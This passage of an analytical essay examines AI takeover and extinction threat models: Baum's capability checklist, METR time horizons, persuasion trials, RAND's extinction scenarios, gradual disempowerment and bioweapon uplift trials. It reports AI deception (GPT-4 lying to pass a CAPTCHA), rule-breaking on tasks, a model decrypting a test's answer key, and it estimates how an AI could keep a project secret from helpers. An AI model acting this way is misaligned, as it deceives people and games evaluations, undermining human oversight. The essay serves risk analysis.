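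Her estimate depends heavily on the figure she starts from. If she used METR's 1.4 instead of two, the same calculation would require methods to improve 1.8 times as fast and labour to rise only about threefold. Staff estimates of their own productivity are also weak evidence, because people find it hard to judge how long their work would have taken without help.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) measured part of the effect more directly. Participants were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours to make a training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the experiment compares the two models but can't confirm a tenfold gain over unaided work. It was also a small pilot with a single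 task.

AI has not yet taken over AI research. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2, a more recent Anthropic model, and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate this research, though METR was uncertain. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models in July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

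This is a large change from 2024 and comes close to the condition that Baum said would worry him. It still differs from his first characteristic because people at Anthropic decide what to train, pay for the computers and own the result. AI is speeding up a company's research programme, but no system is yet known to be improving itself for its own purposes.

### Planning, and the length of a task

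Baum illustrated the planning problem with a test in which researchers asked GPT-4 for a sentence that still makes sense with its words in reverse order, as "Alice likes Bob" does. GPT-4 wrote "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we", and it failed even with a hint about the format. A model that writes one word after another has to plan the end of such a sentence before writing the start.

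The best-known measure of progress since then is METR's time horizon. It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and computer security, and a program can mark them. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. Each model then gets six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve to its results. In a simplified form the curve is:

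probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

In this formula, t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half for any value of b. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them much sooner. METR's human testers had little background on each task, so their times are closer to those of a new freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do a whole day of an employee's job.

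METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the original GPT-4's time horizon at 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, reached 5 hours 20 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about every four months since 2023.

The pace of progress has surprised people who study it. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast was that the best model would reach a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by March Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecast already felt much too conservative.

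In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new version of the measurement, with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a human about a working week. It gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown nearly 700-fold since GPT-4.

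The exact values are unreliable. Opus 4.6's interval ran from about 5 to 66 hours, and Understanding AI quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Few tasks are long enough to distinguish between the best models. As of January, METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated how long the others would take them.

Cheating made the horizon even harder to measure for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) tested in June. The model sometimes passed a task by breaking its rules. METR usually counts such attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours (interval 5 to 40). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, and excluding them gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400). METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust.

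The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times, including failed human attempts that METR had ignored. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons changed much more. A consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put a 40-hour horizon anywhere between about 17 and 92 hours.

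Reliability matters as much as length for a long plan. Peter Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, points out that a 50% success rate is nearly useless for work with several stages. A plan with three such stages would succeed one time in eight. At 80% per stage, a three-stage plan would succeed about half the time and a 20-stage plan about once in 87 attempts. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again can do better, unless the first mistake alerts someone.

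Results outside METR's standard tasks are less impressive. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tests of judgment that accompanied the November update. In one, models designed evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kelly Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compared horizons projected from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's data on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, the projections were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times longer than Google's.

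Naam's comparison is a good reason not to equate a one-week horizon with a week of ordinary office work. It is weaker evidence that models can't plan, because work inside a company depends on unwritten knowledge, and a person new to the company would struggle too.

The measurement also leaves out part of what Baum meant by strategizing, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and no opponents trying to make the plan fail. Kirgis describes one episode that comes a little closer. During a test of web searching, Claude Opus 4.6 began to treat the question as part of a test, worked out which test it was, and decrypted the answer key. Kirgis also quotes a programmer who says the same model operated an online whiteboard through its software interface to play tic-tac-toe, but lost the game. So models no longer fail at basic planning as they did in Baum's examples, but it is much less clear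 how well they would plan against people who knew about the plan and had time to respond.

### Persuading people

When Baum wrote, a story about GPT-4 was the standard example of a manipulative machine. The model asked a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

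Baum called this anecdotal. It shows that a model could produce a useful lie, but one worker on a small job is little evidence of how well models persuade people in general. He also cited an experiment with a game in which one player secretly kills the others while they try to identify the killer. More advanced models did better in the killer's role. However, models often wrote fluent nonsense. When someone asked ChatGPT for management advice on creating a new universe, it gave advice suited to a small business.

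Larger experiments have now compared models with expert persuaders. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. The donations were real, so this part of the study measured what people did as well as what they said they believed. These results make it hard to argue that models persuade only as well as an ordinary motivated human.

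In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested something closer to manipulation. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point. A single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly moved them by 21 points.

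The difference probably arose because the hidden arguments came up only when the user raised the subject, whereas an open conversation presents the whole case at once. The result is evidence against the fear that an assistant could quietly change millions of minds through small remarks. It is less reassuring about direct appeals, which a system could make to one carefully chosen person.

Neither experiment asked anyone to do something dangerous or disloyal. Donors may be glad they gave, and people lose nothing by changing their minds about economic policy. A system trying to take over might need an engineer to leave a security hole open for months while colleagues watched for exactly that. Baum already rated manipulation as one of the models' strengths, and the models have since passed human experts at ordinary persuasion. But we can't tell from these results how often they would succeed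 with a dangerous or disloyal request. Bribery or a false story might also work better than argument.

### New mathematics and a disputed enzyme

Baum's main example of AI in science was Galactica, a model that Meta released to help researchers and withdrew after three days because it made up false science. Other models helped chemists and biologists, but he regarded them as tools for human projects, and his fifth characteristic requires a system that leads the work.

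By the end of 2026, models had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Lean's community certified it as correct the next day. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

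The proof shows that a model can contribute original ideas at the highest level of a science. It is weaker evidence that a system can lead research, because an expert chose the problem and guided the early work. A computer could also check the result without a laboratory, as with the Navier–Stokes proof.

An example from biology illustrates the difficulties better. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. If an agent does as much in an hour as a person, that would be about ten years of work for one person. But finding out what the system does takes experiments, and CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that nobody yet knew the answer in early October.

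The same article describes a dispute over who found it. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that his team there had shared with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

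If Mestre is right about the guidance, we can learn little from the case about whether agents can choose a promising direction, which METR also found them weak at. The agents would still have done an enormous search very quickly. For takeover, the relevant question is whether a system could, without human scientists steering it, develop a technology that gives it power over people. Most such technologies would have to work in the physical world, where agents can't check their results as they can in Lean.

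### Earning money

In 2024, Baum thought language models might earn some income but doubted their business prospects. Their developers were losing a lot of money, and models that made things up and planned badly seemed unlikely to run an economy without people.

AI models now clearly bring in income. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times what it was a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). The company still made an operating loss of $567 million. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the same quarter and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Customers evidently find the models' work worth paying for, although some of the money is for chat and other help to people who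 do most of the work themselves. Hong's tests, in which no model reached an employee's standard, suggest that businesses still need people to check and finish the work.

All this money goes to the companies, which can spend it on restricting their models. Revenue is therefore poor evidence that a system can earn money and buy resources for itself, which is part of Baum's sixth characteristic. An agent could do that only if someone gave it an account, or if it got one by fraud or theft.

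Revenue is more relevant to his gradual route to takeover. A business that replaces a department with agents may lose the staff who knew how to do the work, and competitors may feel they have to follow. People could keep control of their bank accounts and still legally own everything, while switching the systems off became more and more expensive. The economy is a long way from that point, partly because, as Noah Smith notes, mines, power stations and chip factories still need human workers.

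### Ability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to inferring how much power a system could take from what it can do. They distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. An agent might understand a bank's accounts better than any employee and still be unable to move a dollar, while a mediocre manager with signing authority can move millions. In Apollo Research's terms, the agent lacks both the affordance and the permission.

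Narayanan and Kapoor would guard against takeover mainly by limiting the power AI systems get, through restricted access, monitoring, audits and human approval for important actions. Many people who fear takeover concentrate instead on giving AI good goals, because they assume a sufficiently capable system will get power anyway. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to hand over serious decisions slowly, because mistakes are costly and regulators are watching. They point out that humans owe their own power mostly to technology, including AI, so an AI system should be compared with people who have AI systems of their own.

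They also made the testable prediction that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The donation experiment comes close to contradicting this prediction but doesn't, because giving to charity may be what a donor wants to do on reflection.

Three of Baum's abilities are ways to get power that nobody has granted, which is a difficulty for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A system that can hack can give itself permissions, and one that can persuade or pay people can use theirs. Limits on access then work only if the system can't get around them. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that defenders will use the same models to find and repair flaws. That is plausible for a well-run bank, but much less so for a small hospital or a water company with old computers.

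A second difficulty is that people may give the power away. An agent that has to ask before every action is slow, so its users have a reason to approve everything or stop requiring approval. AI companies are an important case because they can adopt a new model immediately and depend heavily on speed. At DeepMind, a human still contributes to most code changes, so the check remains in place there. But a human who approves thousands of lines written by a machine may understand only some of them.

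The distinction is sound, and it means that we can't infer danger from test scores alone, as people often do. It is reassuring only if millions of organisations manage access carefully, and their record with ordinary computer security is mixed.

### Why a full checklist would not be a probability

Two of the gaps Baum described have closed. Models can now plan and carry out long, well-specified tasks and produce original results in mathematics. The gap in self-improvement has narrowed a great deal, although the best evidence comes from one company and is mostly secret. Agents can also break into hardened test networks without help, whereas Baum saw only tools for human hackers. The remaining gaps concern judgment, opponents who fight back, and work in the physical world. By Baum's advice, changes this large are a reason to consider stronger precautions.

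They don't tell us the size of PT. Suppose all six abilities were nearly complete, and that each had a 90% chance of being good enough. If a takeover needed all six, and the chances were independent, the probability would be:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.53

If any one of the six characteristics were enough, because a brilliant hacker doesn't need to persuade anyone, the probability would be 99.9999%. If a takeover needed all six and also something not on the list that had a 1% chance, such as control of factories, the probability would be about 0.5%. The checklist is consistent with all three probabilities, and Baum warns that his characteristics may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

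The abilities also vary in degree, and how much of each a takeover requires depends on the opposition. Persuasion that works on a stranger may fail on a trained guard, and a flaw that lets an agent into a network today may be fixed next week. Every score could rise without changing PT if defences improved just as fast. PK needs separate evidence about what systems try to do when they have the chance, since a model that can prove the Riemann hypothesis could have almost any goals.

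The list is also not a threat model, because it doesn't describe how an AI would use these abilities to take over. Without those steps, nobody can say how much skill at hacking or persuasion would be enough.

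## RAND's attempt to describe how AI could kill everyone

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, which the RAND Corporation published in May 2025, Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon tried to supply the steps missing from Baum's list. RAND is an American research institute best known for its work on nuclear strategy during the cold war.

Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* He and his colleagues were sceptical of the danger and began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They then looked for a counterexample. A scenario counted only if every human being died, so one that left a few thousand survivors in a ruined civilisation did not qualify. They asked only whether an AI could cause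 extinction and did not consider whether it would try to.

By leaving out motive, the team avoided guessing what a future machine would want and could rely on population figures and physical limits. The omission also means that their findings can't be used to estimate how likely extinction is, though Vermeer doubted the value of such estimates. The work was an analysis of scenarios, so its conclusions are expert judgments and not experimental results, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls it a set of wargames and simulations.

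### War, disease and heat

Nine countries have more than 12,000 nuclear warheads between them. If an AI system somehow launched them all, each would have to account for a very large number of people:

8.2 billion people ÷ 12,000 warheads ≈ 683,000 people per warhead

Few targets are that crowded, and the average would get harder to reach once the big cities were gone. Radioactive fallout and nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and crops fail, would kill many people far from any explosion. But the team concluded that there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. They also found that fires in the most fuel-dense places would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. That comparison doesn't rule out extinction, because a smaller disaster might still be large enough to kill everyone.

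The team considered three ways AI might start such a war. A government might give an AI system a part in launch decisions, a system might deceive leaders with propaganda or false technical data, or a system might gain control of the weapons without permission. The team found "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction". This finding covers only extinction, and the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, notes that the RAND team treated deception and unauthorised control as serious risks.

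AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives reasons to think governments won't let AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. An AI making that decision would have to resist enemies' attempts to feed it false data, and there are no past nuclear wars between nuclear-armed opponents to train it on. Domestic laws and international agreements also prohibit fully autonomous nuclear decisions. These are good reasons to doubt that governments would deliberately give AI this power, but they don't protect against a human commander who believes a false warning.

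The arithmetic for disease is simpler. Suppose a disease infected everyone on Earth and killed 99.99% of them:

8.2 billion × 0.0001 = 820,000 survivors

Vermeer writes that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. To leave fewer than 4,000, the disease would have to kill about 99.99995% of humanity. The team thought that an attacker could probably get close to 100% lethality, however, so the number of survivors would depend mainly on how many people the disease never reached:

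survivors = population × (1 − share infected × share of the infected who die)

If one person in a thousand avoided infection, 8.2 million people would live, even if the disease killed everyone it infected. Communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the attacker would then have to reach them or kill them in some other way. The team couldn't determine whether a pandemic was a likely route to extinction, but wrote, "we cannot rule out the possibility". Researchers have separately tested, in controlled trials, whether today's models help people make biological weapons at all.

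The third scenario was deliberate warming. The team didn't think ordinary climate change could kill everyone, even if AI accelerated it, because people could move towards the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and some stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth cool enough for people to live.

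That is less than the mass of plastic the world makes in a year, so modern industry could produce that much. Making it in secret would be much harder. A hidden industry making a million tonnes a year would take 300 years to produce 300 million tonnes, and a faster one would need more factories, workers and raw materials, which inspectors could notice. The Sociable quotes the team as calling this scenario "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis". They added that it was unclear how AI might be instrumental in bringing it about. A government or a very large company already has more of what the plan requires than any AI system does.

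### Why the study didn't prove its hypothesis

The hypothesis covers every scenario anyone could describe, so one successful scenario would have refuted it, but it would have remained unproven even if all three had failed. Only nuclear war clearly failed, and disease remained unresolved. Warming may be the counterexample the team was looking for, depending on how strictly one reads "conclusively", because the team described a physically possible way to kill everyone but did not show that an AI could carry it out.

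The scenarios could also happen together, as the team acknowledged. Suppose three disasters each left 1% of people alive, and surviving one made nobody more or less likely to survive the others. Then:

8.2 billion × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 8,200 survivors

None of the three alone would come close to killing everyone. People at a remote research station or on a self-sufficient island would be more likely than others to survive each one, so the number of survivors would probably be well above 8,200. Those survivors could still die out later. The team warned that a small, scattered population would be much more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

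Vermeer writes that none of these scenarios could happen by accident. The team used them to identify four things an AI system would need to wipe out humanity. It would need extinction as an objective and control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people into helping while hiding what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating without human maintainers, because someone or something would have to go after the last survivors once society had collapsed. The team thinks a system that lacked any of the four would fail. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all of them, perhaps without meaning to.

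He nevertheless opposes halting AI development, arguing that a halt makes sense only if people don't care much about AI's benefits, and that people do care. But people can want the benefits very much and still accept a delay if they think the risk is high enough, so his argument depends on a probability that the study didn't try to estimate. His other recommendations are easier to defend because they would help whatever the source of the danger. They include fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most powerful warming chemicals, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety.

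### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that an AI wouldn't have to begin by killing everyone. Its example is the Dutch surrender of 1940. By its figures, German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, and a country of 9 million gave up:

1,150 ÷ 9,000,000 ≈ 0.013%

The same share of today's world population would be about a million people, whereas RAND's scenarios involve billions of deaths. A system that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. It would no longer have to hide, and it could order people to build whatever it lacked.

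The example leaves out that German troops were already fighting inside the Netherlands when the bombs fell, and could occupy the country after the surrender. A system without soldiers would need people to enforce its orders. Bombing also doesn't always produce surrender. German air raids in 1940 and 1941 killed about 43,000 British civilians out of a population of some 48 million. That is 0.09%, seven times the Dutch share, and Britain fought on. On the other hand, the Dutch regained their freedom after five years because foreign armies defeated Germany, and there would be no foreign armies if a system ruled the whole world.

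One reader of the Observatory's reply thought it had changed the subject. RAND had deliberately asked about ways to cause extinction, he wrote, and losing control wouldn't make nuclear weapons any better at killing everyone. He also complained that the critics offered no concrete strategy of their own. Even a very intelligent system would have limited tools, he argued, so anyone who thought RAND had missed a route should be able to name it. He was told that a ruler can have some of its subjects kill the others, as many governments have done, and that a system in permanent control would not need to act quickly.

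That is a reasonable answer about what could happen after a takeover, but it doesn't explain how the takeover would happen, which is nearly all of the difficulty. The Observatory suggests that a system might manipulate the media so that people don't resist, or steal money and hire people to do the physical work. Both are possible, but the Observatory doesn't explain how manipulating the public or hiring workers would give the system control over armies and governments that wanted to resist.

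The Observatory also argues that people can't predict the plans of something much more intelligent than they are. If so, RAND's failure to find an easy route to extinction is weak evidence that none exists, especially since the team examined only three. But the same argument makes it hard to be confident that there is one. The Observatory's strongest argument is that RAND tested whether an AI could kill everyone while humans still ran the world, and an AI that already ran the world would face much smaller obstacles.

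### Losing power without an attack

Control might also pass to AI systems without any of them trying to take it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems openly by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. They also have influence because employers need workers and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

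This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. States that live on oil revenue partly show what its absence would be like. They depend less on their citizens' taxes, which Kulveit and colleagues argue makes them less responsive to what citizens want. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police and the army, and those people can refuse orders, but there would be no officers to refuse if machines did the policing.

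The process could start with ordinary business decisions. Suppose one insurance company replaces most of its staff with AI agents and cuts its prices. Its competitors do the same or lose their customers. As this spreads through the economy, wages make up a smaller share of income, and the government taxes the AI companies and pays everyone an allowance. People may be richer than before, but the allowance weakens their political position, because they now depend on the state for their income and it needs much less from them. The AI companies can spend their growing profits on lobbying against any law that would slow them down.

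Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the world's resources and decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. AI-run businesses might outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets might stop maintaining the supply chains that keep them alive. Extinction could follow even if no system had it as a goal and each did exactly what its owner asked.

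The early stages might be hard to see. In one simplified model from Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first as automation spreads, then collapse before machines can do every task. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots, adds that people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with independent agents. If such teams did better work but gradually came to express values that their human members didn't hold, important work could reflect human values less and less while people still appeared to be in charge.

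*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios for assuming that AI improves without interruption while society erodes. The objection is a serious problem for any scenario in which governments and economies break down, because chip factories and data centres need reliable power, functioning ports and enforceable contracts. It is less of a problem for relative disempowerment, where crime may fall and public services may improve, so institutions keep working but depend less on people.

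It is harder to show that the loss would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts surviving humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to get it back. People living on a state allowance would not meet the second condition if they could still vote for a different policy and have officials carry it out. Kulveit and colleagues expect that ability to weaken too, because AI could help a state predict protests and stop them before they grow. That is plausible for some governments but much less certain for all of them. A few countries that kept control of their machines might be enough for a recovery, unless stronger neighbours forced them to give it up.

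The account includes a mechanism for each step, and researchers can look for signs of it. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. But they don't estimate how fast any of this would happen or how much influence people could lose before recovery became impossible. Their claim that disempowerment could end in extinction has less support than their claim that people would lose influence, because feeding 8 billion people might cost a very rich automated economy little. They regard most of the obvious remedies, such as requiring human oversight or taxing AI revenue, as stopgaps, since a country that adopted them on its own could fall behind its competitors.

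### The four requirements and a system that acts only online

A system without a body could still have extinction as an objective, because a person could give it that goal. The objective may also be less necessary than RAND's team thought. A sceptical essay in Noema points out that every known case of one species wiping out a less intelligent one involves humans, and argues that intelligence wasn't the decisive factor. People killed off many of those species by hunting them for food or clearing their forests, with no wish to make them extinct. They could do so because they already dominated the places where the animals lived. An online system in a world that humans still run lacks that dominance, so the need for this objective still limits a fast attack, though it is a much weaker limit on a system that already controls most land and energy.

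Control over physical systems is a bigger obstacle. Because software runs a great deal of machinery, an intruder who reaches the right computer can stop a factory within minutes, but keeping a factory running for years takes deliveries, repairs and staff. Online access is therefore more useful for causing disruption than for making things, which RAND's disease and warming scenarios both require. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports Dario Amodei's warning that AI could take over the entire internet in 6 to 12 months. Even if it did, it would still need people to do physical work such as loading trucks.

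It could hire them. The Existential Risk Observatory criticises RAND's team for assuming that the disease scenario would require generally capable robots when people could do the work. This makes control over physical systems depend partly on persuasion, at which models already outperform human experts in some tests. Hiding is harder, and it becomes much harder as a project grows. Suppose each helper has a 1% chance each year of working out what is going on and reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does so within a year is:

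with 100 helpers: 0.99^100 ≈ 37%

with 1,000 helpers: 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.004%

If each helper had only a 0.01% chance per year of exposing the project, because each saw only a small, innocent-looking part of the work, a project with 1,000 helpers would stay secret for a year about 90% of the time. The requirement therefore limits a system mainly when the work looks suspicious or takes a long time. Making hundreds of millions of tonnes of a restricted gas would be both suspicious and slow, but a system might avoid both problems if it only had to persuade a few people to do a small job.

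Operating without humans is the hardest of the four requirements to meet for a system that exists only on servers. The RAND team expected that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". The system would then stop before it could reach the isolated communities whose survival keeps the disease scenario from ending in extinction. For now this probably prevents an online system from killing everyone by itself, though billions might die before the power failed.

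The obstacle may also shrink if people build automated mines, power stations and repair robots, either for ordinary commercial reasons or because a system that had already taken control told them to. Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, describes people gradually automating industries until these can together sustain an economy without humans. Sustaining such an economy would take far more than an agent's ability to keep itself running on rented servers.

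## Trials of whether AI helps people make biological weapons

A person who wanted to start a pandemic wouldn't need machines that can run an economy. RAND's team couldn't rule out human extinction from disease, and, as described earlier, some people fear that a chatbot could supply the skill that most people with the motive lack. Researchers can at least partly test whether chatbots do this, and they have been running trials since 2023.

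### How an uplift trial works

An uplift trial compares people who have a language model and the internet with people who have only the internet. The organisers assign volunteers to the two groups at random, because people who choose to use AI might also be keener or more skilled. Both groups attempt the same task, and experts score the results without knowing who had the model.

Researchers usually report the result as a ratio:

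uplift = success rate with the model ÷ success rate with the internet alone

If 20% of people succeed with the model and 10% without it, the uplift is 2. The rates matter as well as the ratio, because a rise from one success in a million to two in a million is also an uplift of 2.

No responsible organiser can ask volunteers to make a weapon, so every trial uses a proxy, a safer task that resembles part of the real one. It may be a written plan, a set of exam questions or laboratory work with safe materials. A plan tests knowledge and organisation, but experts have to guess whether it would work. Laboratory work replaces some of that guessing with observation, but the organisers supply a room, equipment and materials that an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. None of the proxies tests whether someone would keep working on a weapon for months or could release it effectively.

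A trial's results also depend on which version of the model it uses. Public chatbots refuse many questions about dangerous biology, so a trial that uses them measures what an ordinary user can get. Researchers can switch off the refusals to measure what information the model can provide without them.

### Written plans and an exam for virologists

RAND published one of the first trials in January 2024. Fifteen small teams planned a biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using a language model from the summer of 2023. Experts found no statistically significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64), according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). A p-value of 0.64 means that if the models made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large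 64% of the time. Fifteen teams is a very small sample, and the models repeatedly refused requests from the teams that used them.

OpenAI's study, published the same month, was larger and used a version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. It had 100 participants, half of them biologists with doctorates and half students. On a ten-point scale, access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Neither gain was statistically significant. The larger gain for experts might have been chance, but later reviewers have also suspected that trained people get more out of a model than beginners do.

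By 2025 the models had become much better at written tests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on pandemic preparedness, wrote the Virology Capabilities Test to measure the practical knowledge that scientists use when an experiment goes wrong. An answer counts as correct only if it marks every true statement and no false ones, which keeps scores low. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and outscored 94% of these experts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives a score of about 52% for the best recent models.

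Jasper Götting, who worked on the test, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that his team was shocked. He came to think that people may call such knowledge "tacit" because nobody can hold all the scattered pieces in mind without years of experience, while a model can. That explains the score well, but the virologists who wrote the questions knew which details mattered, and a beginner with a failed experiment may not know what to ask.

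AI companies took the scores seriously. Fortune reported in June 2025 that OpenAI expected some successors of o3 to reach the "high" biological risk rating in its safety rules. Anthropic had just run a trial in which people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with its Claude Opus 4 model scored 2.53 times as high as those with only the internet, according to Gupta and colleagues' list of earlier trials. Anthropic then turned on what it calls ASL-3 protections, which include tighter security for the model's weights and separate programs that block dangerous biology in conversations. The company was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold for these protections, according to gentic.news.

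That was a reasonable precaution, because waiting for certainty would have meant releasing the model first. But the trial is weaker evidence of danger than the ratio suggests, because a plan can score two and a half times as high as another and still fail. Anthropic said of a similar trial in 2025 that even the best plan had mistakes that would have made it fail in practice.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

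Earlier tests of practical laboratory work had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 153, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. Active Site recruited people in the Boston area with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had the internet with all AI tools blocked.

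The volunteers worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. None of the tasks involved a dangerous virus. The staff gave the volunteers goals and safety training but no instructions, and they had to work out which of the available materials they needed. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced each one.

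The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%, overestimating both the volunteers and the models. An organiser of the trial, writing for METR (2026), says the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat.

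The models did seem to help with parts of the work. On the task of keeping cells alive, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059), and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the model group. Yet both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. Over the eight weeks, the model group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that not having them was a disadvantage.

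### How much help the trial could have missed

Headlines about the trial tended to say that AI had made no difference. A short calculation shows why the main result can't support that. The uplift was:

(4 ÷ 77) ÷ (5 ÷ 76) = 0.79

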